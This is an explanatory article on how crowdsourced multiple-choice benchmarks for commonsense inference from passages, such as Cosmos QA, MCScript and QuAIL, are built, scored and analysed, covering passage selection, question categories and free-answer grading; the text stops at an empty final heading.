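# Building crowdsourced multiple-choice benchmarks that test commonsense inference from a passage

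## What these benchmarks test, and why they use multiple choice

A reading comprehension benchmark is a collection of short texts, called *passages*, and questions about them. Researchers use it to measure how well a computer system understands the passages. The systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce words. A passage, a question and a set of answer options make up one *item*. The option that the dataset marks as correct is the *gold answer*, and the others are *distractors*, wrong answers written to look plausible. For many benchmarks, online workers write the distractors, producing a few items at a time for a small fee on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

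Researchers hired workers because they wanted thousands of items, far more than a test alone would need. In the 2010s, a benchmark usually supplied training data as well as test questions. Researchers took a model already trained on general text, trained it further on most of the items (called *fine-tuning*), and then scored it on items they had held back.

One family of benchmarks tests *contextual commonsense inference*, which means combining a passage with everyday knowledge to work out something the passage implies but doesn't state. A reader may have to infer why something happened, what will probably happen next, or what would have happened if events had gone differently.

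### Stated and unstated answers

Many reading tests instead use *span extraction*, in which the system answers by copying a stretch of words, called a span, from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a large test of this kind, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers read a paragraph, typed a question and highlighted the answer in the text. One paragraph describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". This takes some understanding, because the reader has to work out that "under" signals a cause here and not a location, but the answer still appears word for word in the passage.

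*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) contains 35,588 items on about 21,900 passages from personal blogs. In one passage, a blogger finds it humbling to depend on another person each morning for help with clothes, shoelaces and hair. Even small chores now take more effort than ever, and the blogger adds, "I'm not dying after all". The question is why the writer might have needed someone to dress him. The options are that he dislikes putting effort into these tasks, that he has a physical disability, that he is bad at doing his own hair, or none of the above. The answer marked correct is the disability.

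The passage never mentions a disability, so a reader has to infer it. The writer is evidently not a child, adults dress themselves unless something prevents it, and whatever prevents it here makes ordinary tasks hard without being fatal. A physical disability would explain this, but so would a broken arm or a recent operation, perhaps better, since the writer seems to find the situation new. The gold answer is the most plausible of the four options but not the only right answer to the question, which causes problems later, when the options are removed.

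Huang and colleagues require that the correct answer not appear explicitly in the passage and that a reader need the passage to choose it. They illustrate the second requirement with another item, about a hospital patient who walks out of her unit after a suicide attempt, takes the elevator to the top floor and jumps from the roof. The question is what would have happened if the staff had done their job properly. The correct answer is that they would have stopped her before she reached the elevator and she would have lived. Huang and colleagues point out that without the passage, a reader might just as well pick a distractor in which the staff escort her to the elevator or help her reach it sooner. The dressing item meets this requirement less well, because someone who saw only its question and options would probably choose the disability anyway. Researchers can measure how common such items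 are by withholding the passage.

A question can test common sense or reading without testing both. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 questions with no passage. Workers saw a concept such as "river" and three related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote questions that only one of the three would answer. One question is about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and common sense is enough to choose a waterfall over a bridge or a valley. In SQuAD, the passage supplies the answer and common sense adds little. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 of their questions by hand, only 9.1% needed world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's.

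### Why an unstated answer leads to answer options

A span is easy to score because a program can compare two strings. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures that ignore punctuation and articles. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to one of the gold answers. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the fraction of the system's words that occur in the gold answer, and *R* is the fraction of the gold answer's words that the system produced, then F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). For example, if the gold answer is "monsoon trough" and someone answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0, but *P* is 2/4 and *R* is 2/2, so F1 is 0.67. Disagreements like this account for most of the points that people lost on SQuAD, where they scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

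None of this applies to the dressing item. "He has a physical disability", "she can't use her hands" and "recovering from surgery" are all sensible answers, and they have almost no words in common. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difficulty formally, using *A* for the set of all correct answers to a question. To score a free answer, a grader must decide whether it belongs to *A*. String comparison is enough if *A* has one member, but not if it has too many to list. Multiple choice avoids this problem by showing the test-taker one member of *A* and several distractors from outside it, so the grader only has to check whether the chosen letter matches the correct one.

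*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which measured schoolchildren's comprehension efficiently. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) chose the format for testing machines in *MCTest* because it is "objectively gradable", unlike essays, and can still cover causal and counterfactual reasoning. Huang and colleagues similarly say that multiple choice allows "easy and robust evaluation" when the answer is not a span of text in the passage.

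Multiple choice has two drawbacks. Chandak and colleagues stress that the task changes from producing a right answer to telling one apart from wrong ones, and regularities in the options can make the new task much easier. The second drawback particularly affects commonsense questions. Every distractor has to lie outside *A*, which is hard to guarantee when the question is about what is plausible. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question about how Ash will feel after redeeming a failed test by retaking it. The gold answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options preferred "proud". The example comes from Palta and colleagues (2024), who found that people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time.

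### Scoring free answers

Huang and colleagues also tried doing without options. They gave passages and questions to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in a version with 117 million parameters, and had it write answers of its own. For 200 questions, three workers looked at four generated answers each and marked the plausible ones, and an answer counted as correct only if all three workers accepted it. The success rate was 11.0% for the original model and 29.0% after fine-tuning on the passages, questions and gold answers of the training set. (It is not clear whether these are percentages of questions or of answers.)

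Those figures are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but the scoring problem they exposed has lasted longer. The dependable measure was human judgment, which took three paid people per question. The rate of answers that people accepted rose by a factor of 2.6, while BERTScore, an automatic measure that uses a language model to compare meanings, rose only from 41.9 to 44.5. METEOR, an older measure of word matching, rose from 7.2 to 8.6. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, nearly doubled, from 10.7 to 21.0, but anyone relying on the other two automatic measures would have missed most of the improvement.

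By 2025 a language model could take over much of that work. In what Chandak and colleagues call *answer matching*, the model under test sees the question without options and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the gold answer, and decides only whether the two answers mean the same. This is easier than judging correctness without a gold answer. Chandak and colleagues tested several scoring methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured how well each method agreed with the program's results using Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the gold answer and 0.72 without it. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option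 for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

Chandak and colleagues then tested questions with answers in ordinary language. They graded by hand 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam-style questions. The best matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The procedure cost no more than multiple choice, since models write longer responses when they have options to consider. It also changed the ranking of several models. Models from two years earlier were poor matchers, so the method would have worked poorly for earlier benchmark builders.

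Work from 2026 mostly supports the move. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact match missed 42% of correct open answers, which makes it a poor fallback. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), a majority vote of three models agreed with human labels at a rate of 95.33% on a sample of 200 responses. Model graders have known biases, though. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers from the grader's own family of models. Its remedy is to give the grader a full scoring standard, with the official answer and explicit criteria where they exist.

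Two benchmarks of video understanding show that strict grading of free answers can create some of the apparent advantage of multiple choice. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on 200 items with options and 45.0% on the same items without them. Half credit for partly correct answers raised the free-answer score to 55.0%, nearly closing the gap. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) warns that when the only reference is the text of the gold option, a system that identifies the right event but describes it differently can lose credit.

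Answer matching works when a question has one correct answer, paraphrases aside. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that met this requirement and were specific enough to answer without options, which removed more than half of their material. Commonsense questions about a passage seem even less suitable. For the dressing item, a matcher given the gold answer "the writer has a physical disability" may well reject "he broke both wrists", though many people would accept it. Huang and colleagues were encouraged that more than 84% of the generated answers that workers accepted agreed in meaning with a gold answer. But up to 16% of the accepted answers meant something else, and a matcher would have marked them wrong.

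Chandak and colleagues suggest supplying several distinct reference answers for questions with more than one right answer, which seems the right direction, but somebody has to write them. Multiple choice therefore remains defensible for these tests, because many of their questions are of this kind. In 2019 the reason was that grading free answers was too expensive. Balepur and colleagues consider multiple choice suitable for testing comprehension but ill suited to subjective judgement, and a commonsense item about a passage involves some of both. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) still describes the format as the standard in the field.

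### From MCTest to Cosmos QA

MCTest was the forerunner of these datasets. Richardson and colleagues had workers invent stories that a seven-year-old could follow, and chose fiction so that a system could not look the answers up elsewhere. The dataset was good but small. For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) wanted enough items to train neural networks, so they took them from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. They also objected to answers that are spans of the passage, because a system can find many of them by matching words and because the format limits what one can ask.

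*MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) returned to paid workers and narrowed the subject to everyday activities, such as taking a bus or planting a tree. In one text, the narrator buys an oak and plants it in the garden. The answer to "What did the narrator dig the hole with?" is presumably a shovel, though the text does not mention one. Its successor, *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019), used a new collection process and has about 20,000 questions on some 3,500 texts. For half of the questions, the text does not give the answer.

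*ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) made its questions without human question writers, by blanking out a name in sentences from the later part of news articles. The system has to recover the name from those in the opening paragraphs and summary points. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) returned to English exams, this time for dialogues. Cosmos QA, also from 2019, used paid writers and blog passages. Its questions cover causes, effects, facts about people and things, and counterfactuals.

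| Dataset | Paper | Passages | Questions | Source of questions | Answer format | Questions needing common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | Richardson and colleagues | 660 | 2,640 | Paid workers | 4 options | No figure |
| RACE | Lai and colleagues | 27,933 | 97,687 | School exams | 4 options | No figure |
| MCScript | Ostermann and colleagues | about 2,100 | 13,939 | Paid workers | 2 options | 27.4% |
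| ReCoRD | Zhang and colleagues | 80,121 | 120,730 | Automatic, from news | Name from the passage | 75% |
| DREAM | Sun and colleagues | 6,444 | 10,197 | English exams | 3 options | 34% |
| Cosmos QA | Huang and colleagues | about 21,900 | 35,588 | Paid workers | 4 options | 93.8% |

The percentages in the last column should be compared with care because they come from different procedures. For MCScript, five workers looked at each question, and a majority decided whether it could be answered from the text alone. Sun and colleagues had two annotators label a quarter of their development and test questions. Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 questions themselves, and Huang and colleagues sorted 500. Huang and colleagues compare their 93.8% with MCScript's 27.4%, but their figure comes from their own reading of a sample, while MCScript's comes from a vote among workers. Method alone is unlikely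 to explain such a large difference, but its exact size means little.

Cosmos QA says in its introduction that the correct answer cannot be found in the passage as a span, but later reports that "more than 83%" of correct answers are not stated in the passage, which leaves up to 17% that are. This figure and the 93.8% of questions said to need common sense can both be right, because whether a question needs common sense is separate from whether its answer is in the passage. In ReCoRD, every answer is a name in the passage, and three quarters of the sampled questions still need common sense. In DREAM, 83.7% of gold answers are not spans, nearly the same share as in Cosmos QA, yet only about a third of the questions need common sense, since an exam writer can rephrase a stated fact. If the stated share in Cosmos QA is close to 17%, then at least a tenth of its items need common sense even though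 the answer is in the passage. Those items may be good tests of inference, but they do not meet the paper's own condition that the answer go unstated.

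## Choosing the passages

An inference test needs passages with gaps that a reader can fill. In one short story, Cam orders a pizza, takes it home, finds that the store has not cut it, and has to use a chef's knife. The story never says why Cam ordered a pizza, but any reader can infer that Cam was hungry. The example comes from *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021), which turned the sentences of five-sentence stories into about 30,000 why-questions and had three workers answer each one. For 28.82% of the questions, at least two of the three workers found no explicit answer in the story but could still supply one. When new workers checked the answers to a separate set of 464 questions, they judged more than 95% valid.

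The psychology paper *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994) proposes that readers look for an explanation of why a text mentions the actions, events and states it does. According to Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, stories make this search easy because they follow chronological and causal order and revolve around people's goals, as everyday life does. For example, a reader knows without being told that a character will feel hurt if her friends hold a party and don't invite her. Textbooks and essays more often call for specialist knowledge that the reader lacks.

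Clinton, Taylor and colleagues (2020) pooled 19 studies with 1,714 participants in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*. They found that people were better at drawing inferences from stories than from informational texts, by about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.36). The advantage was no larger for inferences that draw on background knowledge than for those that connect two parts of the text. This counts slightly against the idea that everyday knowledge explains the advantage, though 19 studies may be too few to detect such a difference. For benchmark builders, the result matters mainly because people are more likely to agree on a gold answer if the inference is easy for them, and it isn't evidence about what is hard for machines.

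Some gaps in a passage also allow fewer plausible inferences than others. If Katie pours water on a bonfire and the fire goes out, a reader has to infer that the water put it out to connect the two sentences. Clinton and colleagues contrast such inferences with optional ones, including predictions of what will happen next. A story usually leaves fewer plausible causes for an event than plausible sequels, so a question about what happens next is more likely to have several good answers.

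### Cutting blog posts into passages

Huang and colleagues took the stories for Cosmos QA from personal blogs. Bloggers choose their own subjects, so their stories are more varied than those in MCScript, which cover a fixed list of everyday scenarios. Blog posts also contain a lot of information about how everyday events cause one another, as Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) noted in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*.

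The posts come from a collection that the company Spinn3r gave to researchers. *The ICWSM 2009 Spinn3r Dataset* (2009) describes it as 44 million blog posts from August and September 2008. Because the posts are that old, a current model's training data may include some of them. Most blog posts are not stories, so Andrew Gordon and Reid Swanson trained a classifier to find those that were. They defined a story as an account of a specific series of causally related past events, lasting minutes, hours or days, in which the author or someone close to the author took part. *Open-domain Commonsense Reasoning Using Discourse Relations from a Corpus of Weblog Stories* (Gerber, Gordon and Sagae, 2010) reports that 75% of the posts the classifier picked in a test were stories. It counts 960,098 posts in the resulting corpus, while Huang and colleagues give over 1.6 million. The reason for the difference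 is unclear, but Cosmos QA needed only a small fraction of either number.

Huang and colleagues first used a program to divide each post into sentences and *tokens*, which here are words and punctuation marks. BERT, an early language model from Google, then gave each pair of neighbouring sentences a score for how likely they were to belong together. Using these scores, Huang and colleagues cut each post into segments of 30 to 150 words, presumably making the cuts where the scores were low. Finally, they picked one segment at random from each blog. This produced 21,886 passages with an average length of about 70 tokens. (The paper's own table gives a total of 21,866, but its three subsets add up to the higher figure.)

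Seventy tokens is four or five sentences. The corpus that Gerber and colleagues describe has more than 25 million sentences, or about 26 per story, so a typical passage probably contains less than a fifth of the original post. One passage begins "Like me, she had no family or friends". The reader learns that "she" is a nurse who has put her baby in daycare part-time, but never finds out who she is. The question is what would have happened if she had not found a daycare. The gold answer is that she would have looked for a babysitter, and one distractor is that she would have taken the baby to work. The babysitter is a sensible guess, but the rest of the post might have shown whether she could afford one.

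Lal and colleagues' results suggest that far more answers go unstated when a passage lacks earlier text. The share of questions without an explicit answer rose from 28.82% to 55.03% when the question was about the first action in a story. Many events in a segment from the middle of a blog post also have no earlier text to explain them, so cutting gives the benchmark builder more unstated answers. These differ from answers like Cam's hunger, which is unstated because everyone can supply it. The reason the blogger in the dressing item needed help may be unstated only because it was in another paragraph, in which case the reader has to guess at something the blogger had explained. Cosmos QA's count of unstated answers includes both kinds.

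Longer passages would keep more of the evidence, but the workers who write and check the questions would have more to read. *QuAIL*, a later multiple-choice dataset, uses texts of 300 to 350 tokens from news, fiction, blogs and user stories, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quail"*.

The classifier also let through some passages that are not personal stories. One Cosmos QA passage, for example, is a sports news report that the football player Bertrand Berry will miss Sunday's game with a torn groin. Workers checking the items could reject a passage as inappropriate or nonsensical, but they had no reason to reject it for not being a story. This matters to researchers who use the dataset to test narrative understanding. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes experiments that disable a model's internal representations of narrative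 and measure the effect on Cosmos QA, with a set of general-knowledge questions as the non-narrative control. The more non-narrative passages Cosmos QA contains, the weaker its contrast with the control.

### Whether harder passages give harder questions

Personal blogs are easy to read, which might make questions about them easy too. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) expected easy passages to produce easy questions, and tested this in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* by varying the passages while keeping the question-writing procedure the same. Earlier comparisons between datasets could not answer the question because the datasets differed in both their passages and how their questions were written.

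The passages came from seven sources: the children's stories of MCTest, fiction from Project Gutenberg, 1990s articles from the online magazine *Slate*, the school exam texts of RACE, the graduate and law school admission test passages of ReClor, Wikipedia articles on science, and Wikipedia articles on the arts. Workers who had passed a qualification test each received a random passage and wrote a question with four options, for $2. Their instructions were to write questions that were hard but had one clear answer, and included suggested subjects such as characters' motives and the consequences of events. Workers wrote 4,340 questions, 620 for each source. They wrote half of them freely and the other half with the aim of making a model answer incorrectly.

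Five other workers answered each question. Sugawara and colleagues drew two of the five answers at random and kept the question as valid if at least one matched the writer's. This kept 90.3% of the questions. Both answers matched for 65.7%, and these questions formed a stricter "high-agreement" set. The researchers used the majority vote of the other three workers to calculate human accuracy. For machine accuracy, they averaged the results of eight models: four copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points, and four versions of DeBERTa. All eight had been fine-tuned on RACE but not on the new questions. They measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the models' average accuracy, so a question counted as difficult if people could answer it and models couldn't.

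These are the results for the high-agreement questions, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Passage source | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Gap, all questions | Gap, written freely | Gap, written to defeat a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest children's stories | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
| RACE school exams | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
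| ReClor admission tests | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Gutenberg fiction | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 19.7 |
| *Slate* articles | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 19.1 |

The gap between people and models was largest on the simplest texts, the children's stories, where people did best and models did worst. Simple events can evidently support a question that is hard for models. For example, one story is about a surprise party, and the four options for its question differ only in who invited whom.

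Sugawara and colleagues consider the variation between sources small (a standard deviation of 3.6 points around a mean of 14.9) and conclude that source does not significantly affect difficulty. That conclusion may be too strong, since the largest gap is nearly twice the smallest and, with around 400 questions per source, a ten-point difference is probably not due to chance. The table is fairly strong evidence against the original expectation, because the differences mostly run the other way.

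The measurements of individual passages agree. Length had no relation to the gap (a correlation of 0.01), and neither did the frequency of a passage's words (0.02) or two measures of how unpredictable its words and grammar were. For readability, Sugawara and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a text is suited to:

*L* = 0.39*m* + 11.8*n* − 15.59

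Here *m* is the average number of words in a sentence and *n* the average number of syllables in a word. The correlation with the gap was −0.08, so harder passages had slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because people made more mistakes on them. With thousands of questions, even this small correlation is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but readability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gap.

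The questions depended on the passages. When Sugawara and colleagues withheld the passage from the largest DeBERTa model, its accuracy on high-agreement questions fell from about 84% to 44%. Its accuracy without the passage was between 40% and 47% for every source.

### Writing questions to defeat a model

In the other half of the experiment, each question went straight to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. If the model got it wrong, the worker earned an extra dollar. After three failed attempts, the worker could submit the question anyway. UnifiedQA's accuracy was 72.4% on the freely written questions and 27.1% on the questions written this way, which is unsurprising, since they were selected using its mistakes.

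The eight other models are a fairer test, because no worker wrote questions to fool them. Their average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 67.4%, while human accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.7%, so the gap grew from 7.5 points to 18.3. Some of the added difficulty came from worse questions, as the share of valid ones dropped from 92.0% to 88.7%. But most of the added difficulty for models seems to have been real, because they still lost 14.7 points in the high-agreement set, where bad questions should be rarer, while people lost only 2.0.

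However, workers trying to beat the model wrote less varied questions. They tended to write generic ones, such as which of several statements is correct. Questions beginning "how many" were also common among the hard ones, probably because workers learned that numbers often fooled UnifiedQA. Workers who wrote freely produced a more even mix, with more of the easy "why" and "how" questions. Asking workers to beat the model is therefore a poor choice for a benchmark about causes and motives, unless the instructions also specify what the questions are about.

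### What the source does change

Passages had a clearer influence on the kind of question workers wrote. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 high-agreement questions by hand, 70 for each combination of source and writing method, by the reasoning they required. Admission-test passages and *Slate* articles tended to produce questions about the logic of an argument. Those two sources and Gutenberg fiction also led to questions about the author's attitude or the point of the whole passage, which were rare for Wikipedia articles. Stories led to questions about where things happened and in what order. Questions about logic, numbers, place and time were more common among the hard ones, whichever writing method workers used.

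None of the seven sources was a blog, but the children's stories and the fiction come closest. Their results are somewhat reassuring for Cosmos QA, because workers could still use plain prose about ordinary events to write questions that people could answer and models couldn't. The results don't show whether blogs lead to more commonsense inference than fiction or news. Sugawara and colleagues put "why" and "how" questions in one category, whether or not the passage stated the answer, and told workers that the text had to be enough to answer the question, given ordinary background knowledge. Huang and colleagues asked their workers for questions that needed common sense, and that request may have shaped Cosmos QA as much as the blogs did.

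The findings about difficulty are also specific to the models of 2022. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were far weaker than current systems, and once models answer as well as people do, the gap between them is close to zero for every source and can no longer be used to rank the sources. One partial check on newer models comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), which reports that three GPT models did no better on plainly worded questions from mock finance exams than on dense ones. This supports the finding about readability, but the test used exam questions rather than passages for workers to write about. The findings about kinds of question should last longer, at least for the half that workers wrote freely, because no model influenced what they chose to ask.

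## Question categories: causes, effects, facts about entities, counterfactuals

Huang and colleagues showed each worker a passage and asked for up to two questions that related to it and needed common sense. They suggested four categories of question but allowed others. The table illustrates all four with one passage, in which a blogger has cleaned two kitchen cupboards and thrown away a lot of old food. The parents of someone called Dustin like to drop off boxes of it, and most of what the blogger threw out came from last year, when Dustin's great-aunt moved to a retirement home and the family emptied her pantry. The prompt for each category began "What may (or may not)", and the table gives the rest. The first question in the table is from Cosmos QA, and the other three are invented.

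| Category | Rest of the prompt | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of events | "be the plausible reason for an event?" | Why did the blogger decide to clean the cupboards? | More food was coming and needed room |
| Effects of events | "happen before (or after, or during) an event?" | What will the blogger do when the next box arrives? | Put the food in the empty cupboards |
| Facts about entities | "be a plausible fact about someone or something?" | What is probably true of the great-aunt? | She is elderly |
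| Counterfactuals | "happen if an event happens (or did not happen)?" | What if the great-aunt had stayed in her old home? | There would have been less old food to throw away |

The prompts are broader than the names of the categories. The effects prompt includes things that happen before an event, which can't be its effects, and the counterfactual prompt includes things that could still happen. For example, one question about the injured footballer Bertrand Berry is what might happen if his groin doesn't heal in time. This is a question about the future, and a writer could have written it in response to either prompt. The words "or may not" in the prompts also allow questions whose correct answer is the least plausible option.

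### The match with ATOMIC and ConceptNet

Huang and colleagues support their choice of categories by comparing them with two existing collections of everyday knowledge. One is *ATOMIC*, in which Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gathered 877,000 short descriptions of what people can infer from an event. For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment. Three of the four people who built Cosmos QA had also worked on *ATOMIC*.

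ATOMIC sorts these inferences into nine types, which *TransESC* (2023), a paper on emotional support conversations, restates as questions. Three types cover why a person caused the event, what the person had to do beforehand, and how someone would describe the person. Another three cover what effect the event has on the person, what the person will want to do next, and how the person feels. The last three cover the same effects, wants, and feelings for everyone else involved.

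Huang and colleagues say that their four categories cover all nine types, but they don't say which types belong to which category. The match is easy to infer. A person's reason for acting belongs under causes, and a description of the person belongs under facts. The other seven types all fit the effects prompt, since it includes what happens before and after an event, and the counterfactual category isn't needed for any of the nine. The categories therefore cover all nine types only in the sense that a writer *could* ask a question of each type. The prompts didn't require anyone to ask how other people felt, for example.

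The second collection is ConceptNet, which stores each fact as two concepts joined by a named relation. Huang and colleagues match their categories to 19 of these relations, including Causes, HasPrerequisite and MotivatedByGoal. They say these make up about 67.8% of ConceptNet's relation types, which implies a total of 28. This percentage doesn't measure how many of ConceptNet's facts the questions draw on.

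### A counterfactual in two steps

Another Cosmos QA passage is paired with a counterfactual question. A blogger has a headache after a Saturday night when she had so much fun chatting with some "scrap friends" (probably fellow scrapbookers) that she forgot to sleep and went to bed at around seven in the morning. The question is what may have happened if she hadn't chatted with them. The correct answer is that she wouldn't have got up with a headache. The distractors are that she would have done something with scraps at home, that she would have been lonely and stayed up all night, and "none of the above".

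First, the reader has to infer the cause of the headache. The blogger mentions the headache and the late night together but doesn't connect them, so the reader supplies the connection:

chat → no sleep → headache

Then the reader removes the chat and follows the chain again. Without the chat, the blogger presumably goes to bed at a normal hour, sleeps, and wakes without a headache. The distractor about loneliness removes the chat but keeps the sleepless night, giving it a new cause that the passage doesn't support. Huang and colleagues' best model, a modified version of BERT, chose this distractor. They examined 100 of the model's errors and attributed 19 to multi-step inferences like this one.

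The second step assumes that nothing else would have kept her awake or given her a headache. The distractor about scraps is also possible, since she could have spent a quiet evening on her hobby and still slept well. The gold answer is better mainly because it accounts for more of what she wrote. A second correct answer in the dataset, that she would have gone to bed and slept better, stops one step earlier in the same chain.

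### What the writers chose

Counterfactuals like this one were rare. Huang and colleagues sorted by hand 500 answerable questions that workers had written, using seven new labels instead of the four original categories.

| Label | Meaning | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pre- or post-condition | Cause or effect of an event | 27.2% |
| Situational fact | Something a reader can infer from the description of a situation | 23.8% |
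| Motivation | Intention or purpose | 16.0% |
| Reaction | How people or objects may respond to an event | 13.2% |
| Temporal event | What might happen before or after an event | 12.4% |
| Counterfactual | What might happen under a counterfactual condition | 4.4% |
| Other | Cultural norms, for example | 12.6% |

These shares add up to 109.6%, but only 93.8% of the questions needed common sense, so some questions apparently had more than one label. If none had more than two, 79 of the 500 had two. The overlap isn't surprising, since the reason someone did something is both a motivation and a cause.

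The new labels make it hard to compare what Huang and colleagues requested with what they received. The largest group combines causes and effects, which had separate prompts. Situational facts correspond fairly well to facts about entities, and their 23.8% share is close to the 25% that an even split between four categories would give. Only 22 of the sampled questions (4.4%) are counterfactuals. Allowing for sampling error, counterfactuals probably make up between 3% and 6.5% of the whole dataset. A few conditional questions about the future, like the one about Berry, may be under other labels, but strict counterfactuals are clearly scarce.

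Counterfactual questions seem to be rare because they take more effort to write. A worker has to identify a cause and then imagine a different outcome that other people will accept, and a worker who needs only two questions can choose something easier. The passages are unlikely to be the reason, because a writer can turn almost any event into a counterfactual by supposing that it didn't happen. Validation may also have removed some counterfactuals, if the other workers who answered the questions disagreed about them more often.

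Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, saw a similar drift towards easy questions. Their dataset, QuAIL, includes questions that can't be answered from the text. The instructions didn't specify a subject for these, so workers could have asked about causes, durations or anything else. They mostly asked about simple facts and the identity of characters, presumably because those questions were the easiest to think of. Paid writers can produce counterfactuals when the task calls for them, though. In *Possible Stories*, a later dataset, over 60% of the questions need counterfactual reasoning.

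Counterfactuals are so rare that a model that guessed at random on them and answered everything else correctly would lose only about 3.3 points overall. A separate score for counterfactuals is also imprecise if it comes from a small sample. With 22 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 17 points. The full test set of 7,000 questions should contain around 280 counterfactuals, which would reduce the margin to about five points, but someone would have to find and label them first. Comparing models with people would be harder still, because Huang and colleagues measured human accuracy on 200 test questions. Perhaps eight of those were counterfactuals, so a single mistake would change the human score on them by more than 12 points.

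Huang and colleagues also found that the general types of question, such as what happens next, were "not diverse", so a model could often guess the question from the passage and the options.

### Requiring every category

Rogers and colleagues avoided the problem for most of QuAIL by making the categories compulsory. They chose nine types of question that writers could ask about any of their texts. Three can be answered from the text: facts, the order of events, and the identity of characters. Another five need outside knowledge: causes, characters' qualities, characters' beliefs, the state of things after the text ends, and how long events last. The ninth is the unanswerable question. Text Machine Lab's blog post about the project, *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), explains that the researchers chose the types and the texts together by trial and error. A description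 of a landscape, for example, would give writers little to ask about causes.

Each worker read a text and filled in a form with nine sections, one for each question type, with separate instructions and examples. Two workers did this for each of 800 texts, which produced 18 questions per text and roughly equal numbers of each type. For 600 of the texts, the form checked the wording automatically. For example, a question about the order of events had to contain a word such as "before", "after" or "when". For the other 200 texts, all of them fiction, students corrected the questions by hand.

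Rogers and colleagues examined 180 questions from each procedure. Automatic checking left more questions with faulty answers (16.7%, against 11.1% for the students), usually because more than one option was correct. One procedure left 6.7% of questions with the wrong type and the other left 11.7%, but the paper reports the lower figure for automatic checking, while the blog post reports it for the students. The researchers preferred automatic checking because it was much faster and the quality was similar. They had also found that students developed their own habits. For example, a quarter of the questions that students had labelled as being about characters' qualities were really about causes.

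Labeling every question by category lets researchers see where a dataset is weak. Rogers and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longest answer. It scored 46.8% on questions about causes, compared with 35.6% overall and 25% for random guessing. Workers had evidently written long explanations for the correct answers and shorter distractors.

The labels also show that people agree more on some types of question than others. Rogers and colleagues had two volunteers answer 180 questions, about 20 of each type, and compared their answers with the writers' using Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). When the volunteers saw only questions that needed outside knowledge, α was 0.86 for causes, 0.62 for what happened after the text, and 0.37 for durations. The samples are small, but the scores fit the idea that an event has fewer plausible causes than plausible next events.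 They suggest that benchmark builders who want one clear gold answer will have more trouble with effects than with causes.

Agreement also depended on the mix of question types. When all nine types appeared together, α for causes fell to 0.76, and for unanswerable questions it was only 0.25. The volunteers apparently found it hard to judge when a guess was reasonable and when to choose "not enough information". The instructions for a benchmark with many question types therefore have to specify how much guessing is acceptable.

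Balancing the required categories doesn't guarantee variety within each one, because two workers with the same text often asked nearly the same question, such as the cause of the most prominent event. QuAIL's fixed list also has no category for counterfactuals. Few researchers seem to have used the public leaderboard to compare results by question type. Text Machine Lab's *QuAIL* page gives a separate score for each type, but at its last update, in June 2021, it had only two entries, both from the lab itself.

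### Hiding the text from the writers

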